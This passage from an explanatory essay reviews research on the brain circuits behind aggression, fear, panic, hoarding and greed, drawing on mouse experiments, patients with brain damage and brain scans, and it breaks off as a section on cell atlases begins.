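Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues found that inactivating the VMHvl's ESR1 cells reduced female aggression and activating them made females attack. Earlier studies had suggested that the VMHvl's hormone-sensitive cells were essential for aggression in males but not in females. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* reports that activation makes females of the Swiss Webster strain attack but produces sexual behaviour in females of the C57 strain. Different ESR1 cells within the same female also contribute to different behaviours.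 *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes experiments in which silencing one group of these cells reduced sexual receptivity without affecting a mother's aggression. Silencing the rest abolished her aggression and left receptivity intact.

Housing also affects aggression. Hashikawa and colleagues describe an experiment in which a drug activated VMHvl cells in male mice. Males that lived alone attacked both at home and in another mouse's territory. Males that lived in groups attacked only at home, but they also attacked in foreign territory when researchers blocked their sense of smell, apparently because smells from the unfamiliar place had been inhibiting them. The drug made even castrated males more aggressive, so direct activation can partly make up for missing hormones.

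Winning makes a male more likely to fight again. Researchers at New York University gave males easy victories by repeatedly placing a non-aggressive male in their cage for ten minutes. The Transmitter reports that winning on consecutive days set off a series of changes in the connections of the aggression circuit. According to NYU's description of the data, artificially triggering these changes in VMHvl cells also increased aggression. Similarly, after rats repeatedly attacked under electrical stimulation, less current was enough to provoke the next attack. Stimulation without an attack did not have this effect.

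*Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* traces part of the effect of fighting experience to one connection, from the rear of the amygdala to the VMHvl's ESR1 cells. Strengthening that connection with light increased the effect of aggression training, and weakening it reduced the effect. About a quarter of the males did not become more aggressive with training. They had less testosterone than the others, and extra testosterone made both their behaviour and the connection responsive to training. Inherited differences are unlikely to explain why training made only some males more aggressive, because all the mice came from one inbred strain and were almost identical genetically.

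Aggression still counts as an innate drive, because experience seems to affect mainly how easily a male attacks and whom he attacks. Even the difference in how VMHvl cells respond to rivals and mates is partly learned. In sexually inexperienced males, the responses to males and females overlap heavily. They separate only after brief experience with females, in animals that begin to mount and fight. Lin's mice in 2011 were sexually experienced and lived alone, so experience had probably already changed their VMHvl cells before light stimulation.

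## Fear and aggression in brain-injured patients and in brain scans

Most evidence about human drives comes from patients with brain damage and from scans of healthy volunteers, because researchers cannot switch chosen cells on and off in people as they do in mice. Both methods are cruder than the mouse experiments, but people can say what they feel.

### S.M. and the snakes

The best-known patient is a woman whom researchers call S.M. A very rare condition, Urbach-Wiethe disease, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her when she was 44 (*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, 2011).

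S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. When they took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes, rubbed its scales and touched its tongue. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they could bite, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. At a haunted house, she rated her fear at 0 throughout, and she led a group of strangers down the dark hallways, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and poked one in the head.

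Ten clips from scary films did not frighten her either. Other films made her laugh or shout in disgust, so she could still feel other emotions. She also said that most people would find the scary clips frightening, which suggests that she understands what fear is.

S.M. presumably knew that the pet shop and the haunted house were fairly safe, but she has shown the same lack of fear in real danger. People have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Police reports support her account. She recalls feeling upset and angry, but not afraid.

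The researchers think that her cortex can still represent a snake and that her hypothalamus and brainstem can still organise a fear response, but that without the amygdala the representation no longer triggers the response. They predicted that a danger signal from inside the body might still frighten her, because it could act on the brainstem directly.

### Panic without an amygdala

In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (2013), Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues tested S.M. and two other women with the same disease, identical twins known as A.M. and B.G. Each took one deep breath of a gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a brief feeling of suffocation. All three panicked. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to rip off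 their masks. S.M. cried for help. The women said the feeling was completely new to them.

All three patients with amygdala damage panicked when they breathed carbon dioxide, but only 3 of the 12 healthy volunteers did. With so few people, the difference could be luck. If amygdala damage had no effect, there would still be about a 4% chance that the six people who panicked included all three patients. The result surprised the researchers. One of them, John Wemmie, had found in 2009 that the mouse amygdala can detect carbon dioxide and produce fear, and he expected the same in people. The amygdala may instead help to restrain panic. *The amygdala differentially regulates defensive behaviors evoked* (2020), by Wemmie and others, reports some support for this in mice. Mice with amygdala damage froze less than other mice when they breathed 10% carbon dioxide, but they also began to jump, which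 the other mice did not.

At least one form of self-preservation, the struggle against suffocation, therefore does not need the amygdala. The struggle probably starts in the brainstem. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* identifies a brainstem nucleus as the main carbon dioxide sensor for breathing and estimates that its cells are about ten times as sensitive as those in the amygdala. The rest of the response may depend on higher structures, because the women still had a hypothalamus and an insula, a part of the cortex that receives signals from the body.

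Carbon dioxide acts on several kinds of sensor, including some inside the brain. So in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues gave the twins isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that acts mainly on the body. It makes the heart pound and can cause breathlessness. Both twins became anxious, but only B.G. panicked, as did 4 of 15 healthy women. A.M. felt her heart pounding but reported no breathlessness, whereas every healthy woman reported some. The twins have the same genes and nearly the same brain damage, so neither easily explains the difference. Perhaps A.M. did not panic because she did not feel short of breath, though one pair of twins is not enough to establish that.

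The amygdala still seems to matter for anticipating danger. Just before they inhaled the carbon dioxide, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up. The three patients showed no such fear beforehand, although they knew that something unpleasant might be coming.

These women tried to escape the gas, whether or not they feel fear as other people do. The Psychologist raises that question and notes that S.M. talks about fear appropriately.

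A bigger problem is that findings from S.M. may not generalise. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites another patient with amygdala damage who expresses a normal range of emotion, and notes that half of the reported patients recognise fear in others normally. Some infant monkeys with amygdala damage even grimaced and screamed more than healthy ones when they met other monkeys. Damage elsewhere may also contribute to S.M.'s behaviour. *Patient SM*, from How Emotions Are Made, argues that other regions densely connected to the amygdala very likely play a part.

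### Aggression and the human hypothalamus

In mice, activating certain cells in the hypothalamus starts a fight, but the evidence in humans is much more limited. *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression* reports that researchers have linked the part of the hypothalamus nearer the midline to aggression between members of the same species in every animal studied, including humans. But *Hypothalamic subunit volumes and relations to violence and psychopathy in male offenders* notes that few studies have examined the hypothalamus in living people.

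Tumours provide some evidence. *Hypothalamic Endocrine Tumors* lists anger, confusion and depression among the psychological changes they can cause. The anger is hard to trace to particular cells, because a tumour large enough to destroy hypothalamic nuclei also raises pressure inside the skull, squeezes neighbouring tissue and can upset the body's hormones. It is also impossible to say how often such damage makes people aggressive without a count of the patients who had similar tumours and stayed calm.

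It isn't clear whether human aggression goes with too much activity in the hypothalamus or too little. *Epilepsy, Antiepileptic Drugs, and Aggression* cites a scanning study that found low hypothalamic activity in men who had committed domestic violence. In mice, however, silencing attack cells reduces fighting, which suggests that damage would make people calmer. These findings are compatible if the hypothalamus also contains cells that restrain aggression, and if tumours affect both kinds of cell at once and scans measure them together. In *Multi-centre analysis of networks and genes modulated by hypothalamic stimulation*, 91% of patients with aggressive behaviour improved when doctors stimulated the back of the hypothalamus, but it is unclear whether this made its cells more or less active.

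### Veterans with frontal injuries

The evidence on the frontal lobes is better because it comes from a large group of people who were not selected for being violent. *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression* (Grafman, Schwab and colleagues, 1996) used a registry of 1,221 American soldiers who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam between 1967 and 1970. About 15 years later, 1,118 were still alive and 520 came for examination. The study of aggression covered the 279 whose relatives or friends returned questionnaires, and 57 veterans without head injuries. Most of those who answered were wives.

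They reported how often the veteran did each of 15 things, such as cursing at people or threatening to injure someone, and the researchers counted those he did at least sometimes. Veterans whose wounds affected only the middle or only the underside of the frontal lobes scored higher than both the uninjured men and the men with wounds elsewhere. These groups were small, with 20 and 14 men. The total amount of brain tissue lost made no difference, so the location of the wound seems to matter more than its size.

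Most of this aggression was verbal. Relatives described up to 60% of the patients as easily annoyed, but even among men with purely frontal wounds, no more than 14% got into fights. The findings fit the researchers' view that the frontal cortex stores knowledge of social rules, which normally holds back cruder reactions to provocation. They also resemble results in cats, where stimulating parts of the prefrontal cortex weakened rage.

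The researchers also expected more aggression after wounds to the front of the temporal lobe, because such wounds might reach the amygdala. But according to their families, the 13 men whose wounds affected only that area were no more aggressive than the uninjured men. The injured men did describe themselves as angrier.

### Networks of lesion sites

Many people become aggressive after damage outside the frontal lobes. Researchers use lesion network mapping to test whether these scattered injuries affect the same network. They mark each injury on a standard brain, then use scans of healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at that site. Finally, they check which of these regions the different injury sites have in common.

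Peng, Schaper and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping lesion-related human aggression to a common brain network*, applied this method to 182 Vietnam veterans with penetrating head injuries. The injuries associated with aggression were in many parts of the brain but shared connections to a region in the right prefrontal cortex. Activity in the amygdala tended to fall when activity in this network rose. This is consistent with the prefrontal cortex restraining the amygdala, but a correlation cannot show which region affects the other.

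Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, collected 61 published cases of people who became aggressive or irritable after a brain injury, stroke or tumour. They searched a medical database, and the references of the papers they found, for case reports with a usable picture of the damage. The reports on 11 patients did not describe their behaviour, but the researchers included them because their crimes were violent. Forty-seven of the 61 were male. The damage was most often in the frontal lobe (23 cases) or the temporal lobe (22).

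The cases did not fit a single network well, so the researchers used a computer to sort them by their connections, which produced two groups. In one, with 14 patients, the injuries shared connections to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region important for motivation and control. In the other, with 47, they shared connections to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and to the amygdala and hippocampus. Both patterns differed from those of 716 injuries that had caused other symptoms. The smaller group's network closely resembled the one Peng and colleagues had found in veterans, but the larger group's hardly did.

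The larger group's network also resembled one that an earlier study had linked to criminal behaviour, but this is weak confirmation because 29 of the 61 patients were in both studies. Doctors are also more likely to write up a patient who turns violent than one with the same injury who does not, so the 61 cases cannot show how likely any particular injury is to lead to violence.

The method is also in dispute. Martijn van den Heuvel's team points out that many of these studies find almost identical networks whatever the disorder, VU Amsterdam reports. According to The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, the team's mathematical analysis suggests that the map for any condition would eventually look nearly the same. Shan Siddiqi, a co-author of the veterans study, once had similar worries but became convinced that the results were real. Comparing aggression with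 other symptoms, as Miller and colleagues did, partly answers the objection. Even so, Grafman's work with veterans is stronger evidence that frontal damage can increase aggression, because it does not depend on this method.

None of these maps rules out a role for the brainstem. Severe damage there often kills or disables people, so patients who survive it and become aggressive may be too rare to affect the results.

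### A predator in the scanner

Scans can reveal activity in an undamaged brainstem. In 2007 Dean Mobbs and his colleagues at University College London scanned 14 healthy volunteers while they moved a blue triangle through a maze on a screen. A grey circle, the predator, wandered about, then turned red and began to chase the triangle. If it caught the triangle, which happened in about two-thirds of the chases, the volunteer received one or three electric shocks, depending on the trial. In a comparison task, the volunteers copied the triangle's movements from an earlier chase with no risk of a shock, which helped to separate the effects of the threat from those of moving and watching the screen.

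While the predator was far away, activity was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. As the predator approached, activity shifted towards the PAG, and the shift was strongest when volunteers risked three shocks. The researchers excluded the moments when volunteers received shocks from the analysis, so pain does not explain the change. Volunteers who reported more dread of being caught also had more PAG activity, though 14 people are too few for a reliable comparison between individuals.

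Later experiments found a similar pattern. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* describes a follow-up in which people made more steering mistakes when harm was imminent. They also reported the most panic then, and their panic ratings rose with PAG activity. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Has Separate ‘Fear Circuits’ for Dealing with Immediate and Distant Threats*, Mobbs compares the two circuits to a seesaw, because activity in one falls as activity in the other rises.

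These results fit the experiments in which the PAG triggers flight in mice, and the reports of terror from patients with electrodes in the PAG. But a scan cannot show that the PAG made the volunteers flee. The PAG also suppresses pain, for example, so it might have been preparing the body for a shock.

These structures are hard to study because they are so small. The human PAG is only a few millimetres across, so a typical scan takes just a few measurements across its width, and the brainstem moves slightly with every heartbeat. Mobbs and his colleagues warned that they could not reliably separate the PAG's columns, which have different effects in rats. *The human hypothalamus coordinates switching between different survival actions* used scans designed to pick up more signal from the hypothalamus, and software that outlined it in each person's brain. Volunteers switched between hunting virtual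 prey and escaping a virtual predator. Patterns of activity in the hypothalamus and the PAG reflected these switches, but not similar changes of movement outside a survival setting. Even this method averages over large numbers of cells, so it could not separate neighbouring cells with opposite effects, such as those that make a mouse attack and those that make it flee.

Most human fears also differ from a chase because nothing resembling a predator is present. People worry about developing an illness or being poor in old age. These fears depend on imagining the future, which involves the cortex. Distant threats in the game engaged the prefrontal cortex even though the volunteers could see the predator on the screen and it was only seconds away.

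## Hoarding, collecting and greed

No experiment has found a brain structure that produces greed. The closest evidence is about narrower behaviours, such as storing food, chasing objects, collecting useless things, and buying or gambling without restraint. Some of these behaviours begin with signals from the hypothalamus or midbrain, but hoarding also requires much of the forebrain. Wanting money also depends on learning, since money matters to people only once they know what it is.

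### Signals that make animals store food

In 1967 Herberg and Blundell stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats that had eaten their fill, and the rats hoarded food. The stimulation evidently replaced something that a food shortage normally provides. Valenstein's objections to such experiments apply here too, so the result shows that stimulation can start hoarding, but not that the lateral hypothalamus contains a circuit for it.

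More specific evidence comes from studies of hormones and chemical messengers, mostly in Siberian hamsters. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues describe an experiment in which hamsters received enough ghrelin to match the level after a 48-hour fast. They ate slightly more at first, then hoarded far more than usual for a long time. Ghrelin stimulates the AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, which release the messengers agouti-related protein and neuropeptide Y. *Neural and hormonal control of food hoarding* (Bartness, Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues, 2011) reports that injecting either messenger into the brains of well-fed hamsters reproduces the rise in hoarding that follows a fast. Leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, reduces hoarding, and so does a gut hormone that signals fullness.

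These messengers affect eating and hoarding through partly separate routes. Damage to the arcuate nucleus, where the AgRP neurons lie, weakens the effect of neuropeptide Y on eating but not on hoarding. Neuropeptide Y also acts on one type of receptor to increase eating and on another to increase hoarding.

Eating and hoarding also differ in timing. After a combined injection of both messengers, hamsters ate more within an hour, while two areas of the hypothalamus were active. Hoarding increased later, 4 to 14 hours after the injection, when the central nucleus of the amygdala and a region beneath the thalamus had also become active. The arcuate nucleus was not active when hoarding increased. It may still play a role in hoarding during a natural fast, because the injections supplied the messengers it normally releases.

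Laboratory rats hoard food even when they have not been deprived of it, although deprivation makes them start sooner and collect more. Some findings fit an early theory that animals hoard to make up for a deficit that builds up over days or weeks, but the theory does not explain why rats hoard without deprivation. Hamsters can also hoard to prepare for future needs. They hoard much more during pregnancy and while nursing, and cold and day length also affect how much they store.

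These influences all concern energy, and they can reduce or increase hoarding. Leptin lowers the amount that hamsters store after a fast. Researchers have measured rats' motive to hoard by how much weight a rat must lose before it hoards substantially more. Corticotropin-releasing hormone, a stress messenger, weakens this motive, while cold strengthens it.

### Chasing and retrieving objects

Some experiments have made animals interested in a wider range of things. *Control of feeding by a bottom-up midbrain-subthalamic pathway* (Reis, Maesta-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that activating the fibres from the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus to the PAG makes mice follow inedible objects as well as crickets.

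Another pathway runs from the same area to the lateral hypothalamus. In *Lateral Hypothalamus Calcium/Calmodulin-Dependent Protein Kinase II α Neurons Encode Novelty-Seeking Signals*, mice with this pathway switched on by light jumped to reach a hanging object, and chased, bit and retrieved objects. They preferred an object to a female, and did not become more aggressive towards other mice. Of these behaviours, retrieval most resembles collecting, but the mice may have been exploring or hunting the objects. Retrieval would count as acquisitiveness only if the mice kept adding to a store.

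Reis and colleagues looked for cells in the PAG itself that might drive this kind of pursuit. They studied inhibitory cells in its lateral and lower parts while mice hunted live crickets or ate walnuts. The cells were more active before the mice ate than while they ate. Silencing the cells made mice eat less walnut and catch fewer crickets, and activating them with light had the opposite effect. Mice ate more even when the researchers turned the light off at the first bite, so the cells were not simply driving jaw movements.

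The stimulated mice also explored more. They reared up in an empty box, climbed a ladder sooner and dipped their heads into more holes in the floor. They preferred a chamber where the light came on. When a researcher moved a ball on a stick along a path that spelled "BG", stimulated mice followed it closely, while control mice ignored it.

However, when a walnut and an object hung out of reach in opposite corners, stimulation increased the time mice spent near the walnut but not near the object. The ball may have attracted them because it moved like prey. In another test, the mice had to stand on an electrified grid to reach a walnut. Shocks reduced how much both groups ate, but stimulation restored eating in the seven mice with light-sensitive cells. Stimulation did not dull their reaction to pain or make them less wary of a live rat, so they seem to have wanted the food enough to bear the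 shocks.

Besides passing commands down to the muscles, these cells send fibres up to the zona incerta, a small forebrain region beneath the thalamus. Those fibres became active as mice approached a walnut behind a wire screen, before the mice could touch or eat it, but not as they approached an inedible object. Silencing the fibres reduced eating and hunting. The midbrain can therefore contribute to the search for food as well as to the final act. The experiments on decerebrate rats could not have shown this, because the surgery cut every upward connection.

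Calling this a midbrain source of greed would overstate the finding. The mice did not gather walnuts for later, and the researchers' comparison with compulsive eating seems fair.

### Why hoarding also needs the forebrain

Rats without a cortex still seek food but do not hoard it, so hunger alone is not enough to produce hoarding. A hoarding rat has to find food, refrain from eating it on the spot, carry it back to a particular place and set out again. Decorticate rats might have lost the motive to hoard, the ability to organise the trips, or the ability to grip a food pellet well.

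Experiments on dopamine help to rule out the explanation that rats stop hoarding only because they move less. In *Effects of intra-accumbens dopaminergic grafts on behavioral deficits induced by 6-OHDA lesions*, Le Moal, Herman and colleagues (1988) used a toxin to destroy dopamine fibres in rats' brains. In some rats the damage was mainly in the nucleus accumbens, while in others the toxin destroyed the fibres that run from the midbrain to all the forebrain regions involved in motivation, including the amygdala and septum. Both groups moved and explored less, and stopped hoarding.

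The researchers then implanted new dopamine cells in the nucleus accumbens. In rats with the limited damage, hoarding and the other behaviours recovered, some of them only when a drug stimulated the implanted cells. In rats with the wider damage, the implants restored movement but not hoarding, so inactivity alone did not explain why these rats failed to hoard. Hoarding seems to need dopamine in several forebrain regions at once.

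The prefrontal cortex is probably involved in hoarding. Kalsbeek, De Bruin and colleagues (1988), in *Neonatal thermal lesions of the mesolimbocortical dopaminergic projection decrease food-hoarding behavior*, used heat to damage dopamine cells in the midbrain of newborn rats. As adults, these rats hoarded less, and the amount they hoarded correlated with the level of dopamine in the medial prefrontal cortex. This correlation suggests a role for the cortex, but the damage was in the midbrain and also affected other regions that these cells project to.

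Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues report that hoarding also activates dopamine-producing cells in Mongolian gerbils, which hoard naturally, and suggest that such animals find hoarding especially rewarding. *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation Are Associated with Activation* describes a similar link in male Brandt's voles, which ate and hoarded more after going without food. The dopamine activity might equally reflect reward, the effort of carrying food or the excitement of finding it.

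The simplest interpretation of these results is that structures below the cortex produce an impulse to seek and gather, and the forebrain turns it into hoarding. Dopamine cells in the midbrain connect the two, but they can sustain hoarding only if they reach the right parts of the forebrain. So it is misleading to say that hoarding comes from the brainstem, even though damage to a small part of the brainstem can reduce it.

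The weakness of this evidence is that the findings on chemical messengers come largely from hamsters, which depend on their food stores, while those on brain damage come largely from laboratory rats. Bartness and colleagues note that wild rats do not hoard food. Hoarding in laboratory rats may therefore be fragile, and many kinds of brain damage could disrupt it. Hamsters would provide a fairer test of whether the urge to hoard can survive without the cortex.

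### Collecting after frontal lobe damage

In people, damage to part of the cortex can have the opposite effect. *A neural basis for collecting behaviour in humans* (Anderson, Damasio and Damasio, 2005) reported on 86 people with damage confined to particular areas of the forebrain. None had a history of psychiatric illness or abnormal collecting before the damage. A close relative of each person answered a standard questionnaire about what the person acquired and failed to throw away, and the researchers mapped the damage with detailed scans.

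Thirteen of the 86 patients, or 15%, had become abnormal collectors. They filled their homes with useless objects and continued despite obvious harm and other people's attempts to stop them. All 13 had damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in an area that included the anterior cingulate cortex and the front tip of the right hemisphere. They did as well as the other patients on tests of memory and planning, so they were not simply forgetting what they owned or failing to organise it.

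Most of the structures below the cortex that drive hoarding in rodents were undamaged. Anderson and colleagues infer that these structures create a tendency to collect, which the frontal cortex normally adjusts to suit the circumstances. Damage to the cortex would then release the tendency, much as Cannon thought that removing a cat's cortex released its rage.

Hillman's objection to Cannon also applies here. The frontal cortex may help a person judge what is worth keeping, in which case damage would lead to useless collections without releasing a constant urge. The patients' indiscriminate choice of objects fits this account rather well. Their scans located the missing tissue but did not measure whether the hypothalamus or midbrain was unusually active, so they cannot show whether the damage released an urge or impaired judgement. The finding that all the collectors had this damage also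 does not show that everyone with this damage becomes a collector.

Losing cortex made people collect but stopped rats from hoarding, and the amount lost may be part of the reason. The patients kept most of their cortex and could still shop, carry and store things, whereas the rats had lost nearly all of theirs. The behaviours also differ, because a person's clutter depends on how little they throw away as well as how much they bring home, while a rat's hoard reflects how much food it brings home.

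Difficulty discarding things is central to hoarding disorder, which affects people with no obvious brain damage. The disorder tends to last for years and respond poorly to treatment, and the clutter can become dangerous. In 2012 David Tolin and his colleagues scanned the brains of 43 people with the disorder, 31 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 33 healthy volunteers as they decided whether to keep or shred their own junk mail and papers belonging to the researchers.

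The people with hoarding disorder chose to shred less of their own paper than the others did. While making these decisions, they had unusually high activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. When the paper belonged to someone else, activity in the same regions was unusually low. This supports a role for the anterior cingulate, one of the regions damaged in Anderson's collectors, but the pattern does not look like a simple loss of function. These people seem to find decisions about their own possessions unusually important or difficult.

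Neither group was necessarily greedy, because hoarding and greed can each occur without the other. Someone who cannot part with old newspapers, for example, may have no interest in a larger salary.

### Prader-Willi syndrome

Prader-Willi syndrome provides stronger evidence for a drive that originates deep in the brain. This genetic disorder affects roughly one in 15,000 to 20,000 people and arises when certain genes on the copy of chromosome 15 inherited from the father are missing or inactive. Babies with the syndrome are floppy and feed poorly. Later in childhood, most develop an intense appetite, and many search for food, hide it or steal it. Families often have to lock the kitchen. A grant summary on Grantome describes the food hoarding as uncontrollable.

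Doctors have long suspected the hypothalamus, because people with the syndrome also have problems with growth, puberty and body temperature. In 2018 Elena Bochukova and her colleagues examined hypothalamic tissue from a few people with the syndrome who had died. The gene for AgRP was more active in this tissue than in tissue from people without the syndrome, as if the brain were responding to a fast. Because the sample was small and the people had lived with illness and obesity for years, it is hard to tell which changes caused the hunger and which resulted from it.

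Patients' ghrelin levels are also several times higher than those of equally obese people without the syndrome. Extra ghrelin makes hamsters hoard, but high ghrelin alone probably does not explain the patients' behaviour. In small trials, a drug called octreotide lowered their ghrelin without reducing their appetite.

Some people with the syndrome steal money to buy food, so money becomes a means of satisfying hunger. They may also hoard things they can't eat. When Elisabeth Dykens and her colleagues surveyed 91 people with the syndrome in 1996, hoarding was among the most common compulsive symptoms, and it included inedible objects. But people with the syndrome also often insist on order and symmetry and ask the same questions repeatedly. Their hoarding of objects may belong with these compulsions rather than reflect an overactive drive to acquire.

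### Dopamine drugs, buying and gambling

Treatment for Parkinson's disease can make people who were careful with money start gambling or shopping compulsively. The disease destroys dopamine cells in the midbrain. Doctors often treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors.

In 2010 the psychiatrist Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues reported on 3,090 treated patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They screened each patient for four problems, and 13.6% had at least one.

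| Problem | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 5.7% |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5% |

Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. The survey covered a single point in time, and doctors had not assigned the drugs at random. Younger patients, for instance, were more likely to have these problems and are also more likely to receive agonists.

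Other evidence makes it likely that the drugs are partly responsible. In 2013 Weintraub's team compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people. About a fifth of each group reported some symptom of poor impulse control, so the disease alone did not seem to raise the risk. Doctors have also seen compulsive gambling in people without Parkinson's disease who take dopamine agonists for restless legs or pituitary tumours. In many patients the behaviour fades after doctors reduce or stop the drug.

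One patient may gamble away his savings while another eats or seeks sex compulsively. This variety fits the idea that the drugs make rewards in general more attractive better than the idea that they activate an inborn drive for wealth. The effect would then depend on what a person already finds attractive. In Weintraub's survey, patients with a family history of gambling problems were at greater risk. These cases do not show that the urge arises in the brainstem, because the drugs reach receptors throughout the brain, many of them in the striatum.

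Gambling is also a poor way to become rich. A patient who keeps playing a slot machine while losing money may want the next win, or the excitement of waiting for it, more than the money.

### How researchers measure greed

Psychologists usually measure greed by asking people about themselves. In 2015 Terri Seuntjens and her colleagues published a widely used questionnaire with seven statements. People rate how far they agree, for example, that one can never have too much money, or that they start thinking about the next thing they want as soon as they have acquired something. In their studies, people with higher scores kept more for themselves in economic games.

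The questionnaire measures insatiability better than a count of possessions would, but people may not recognise or admit their own greed. It also cannot show where the trait came from. An inborn desire, a childhood in poverty or a job in which everyone compares bonuses could each lead someone to agree that one can never have too much money.

Few studies have examined the brains of greedy people, and most of those concern risk. Also in 2015, Patrick Mussel and his colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while volunteers inflated a virtual balloon. Each pump earned more money, but the balloon could burst and wipe out the winnings. Greedier volunteers took more risks. Their brain responses to good and bad outcomes also differed less, which may mean they learned less from their losses.

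In a 2019 study by Weiwei Li and colleagues at Peking University, volunteers accepted or refused gambles in which they could win or lose money. Greedier people took more risks, mainly because they gave less weight to possible losses and not because they had a general taste for uncertainty. Greed was associated with differences in the frontal lobes, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and helps to represent how rewarding something is.

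These correlations don't show which is the cause and which is the effect, because years of chasing money could change how the brain responds to a loss. They also provide little information about the brainstem, which neither scalp electrodes nor ordinary scans measure well.

### How the brain responds to money and food

In 2013 Guillaume Sescousse and his colleagues combined 87 brain-scanning studies of ordinary volunteers' responses to money, food and erotic pictures. All three rewards activated the ventral striatum, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the insula. Money was more likely than the other rewards to activate the front part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

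The brain regions that respond to both money and food also respond to music, praise and many other things that people enjoy, so the overlap doesn't show that the brain treats money as a kind of food. These regions seem to register how much a person values something, for whatever reason. The orbitofrontal cortex responds to tastes and pleasant touch, and it also learns which sights and sounds predict them. Money could acquire its value in the same way.

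In 2011, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher separated the two rewards more carefully by scanning people as they chose between gambles for food or money. They looked for brain activity that rose with the value each person placed on the prize. One part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the value of both rewards. A region in or near the hypothalamus tracked the value of food but not money, while the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, tracked the value of money but not food.

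This is roughly what one would expect if hunger had its own inborn machinery and the system came to respond to money later, through learning. A single scanning experiment cannot rule out hypothalamic cells that respond to money, but this one does not support the idea that wealth directly satisfies a need that the hypothalamus monitors.

### An inborn drive or learned value?

There are two main explanations for why people pursue more than they can use. One is that they inherit a drive to acquire, which was once directed at food and tools and is now directed at money. The other is that they inherit narrower drives, such as hunger, fear and a concern for status, and learn that money helps satisfy all of them. In that case, people would find it hard to get enough money because it has so many uses and there is always another danger to insure against or another neighbour to outdo.

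Animals can learn to value objects they have no innate drive to acquire. In the 1930s the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put tokens into a machine that gave them grapes. The chimpanzees then worked to earn tokens, even when they had to wait before spending them, and learned to prefer these tokens to ones that bought nothing. But the tokens were a means to food, so the experiment does not explain why someone would keep earning after every foreseeable need is met.

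Hsee's volunteers, who earned surplus chocolates, came closer to that. An inborn drive to acquire would explain the surplus, but so would a habit of earning, learned in a world where more pay is usually better. Asking the volunteers what they wanted easily reduced the surplus, which fits a learned habit better than an inborn drive.

Researchers could separate the accounts by testing what happens when the things people gather become useless. A learned desire for money should weaken once money can no longer buy food, safety or admiration, while an inborn drive to acquire should persist. But strong habits also persist for a while after their reward has gone, so researchers would need to test whether people make new efforts to get the useless money, as Miller's stimulated rats learned new routes to food, and not only whether they repeat what they did before.

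Comparing cultures can help show whether the urge to keep things is inborn. People tend to value an object more once they own it. In 2014 Coren Apicella and her colleagues tested this among the Hadza, who live mainly by hunting and gathering in Tanzania. They gave each person one of two similar items and offered to exchange it for the other. Hadza who lived far from markets accepted about half the time, as they would if ownership made no difference. Those who often dealt with tourists and traders accepted only about a quarter of the time.

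Experience with markets, or something that goes with it, therefore seems to strengthen attachment to possessions. The Hadza also share food and tools widely, so the isolated groups may have learned not to cling to things. There may also be an inborn bias specific to food. In a 2007 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and her colleagues, chimpanzees were reluctant to exchange a food they had just received for another they liked about as much, but showed no such reluctance with toys.

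An inborn drive should also appear in young children before they understand what money or status can do, and take a similar form in families that treat possessions very differently. A high correlation between identical twins would not be enough to show that the drive is inborn, because twins could inherit a tendency to worry and then both learn that savings are reassuring.

The most direct evidence would be finding a group of cells that controls acquisition in general. Activating them should make a well-fed animal gather food, nesting material and useless objects, and keep adding to the pile. Silencing them should reduce all of this gathering without making the animal eat less. The PAG cells that Reis and colleagues studied do not meet this standard, because stimulated mice preferred a walnut to an object and silenced mice ate less. The pathway that made mice retrieve objects is a better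 candidate, and the next step is to test whether those mice would build a store.

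## Cell types and brain comparisons across species

A list of the cell types in a brain makes it easier to look for the cells that control acquisition or any other drive. Neuroscientists now have such lists, called cell atlases, for the whole mouse brain and, in less detail, for the human brain.

### How researchers make a cell atlas

Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones. An active gene is copied into RNA, so a cell's RNA shows which genes it is using. To make an atlas, researchers cut a brain into small pieces, separate these into single cells or cell nuclei, and attach a different chemical label to the RNA from each one. They read the RNA from a huge number of cells together and use the labels to tell which cell each piece came from. A computer groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, and each cluster is a candidate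 cell type.

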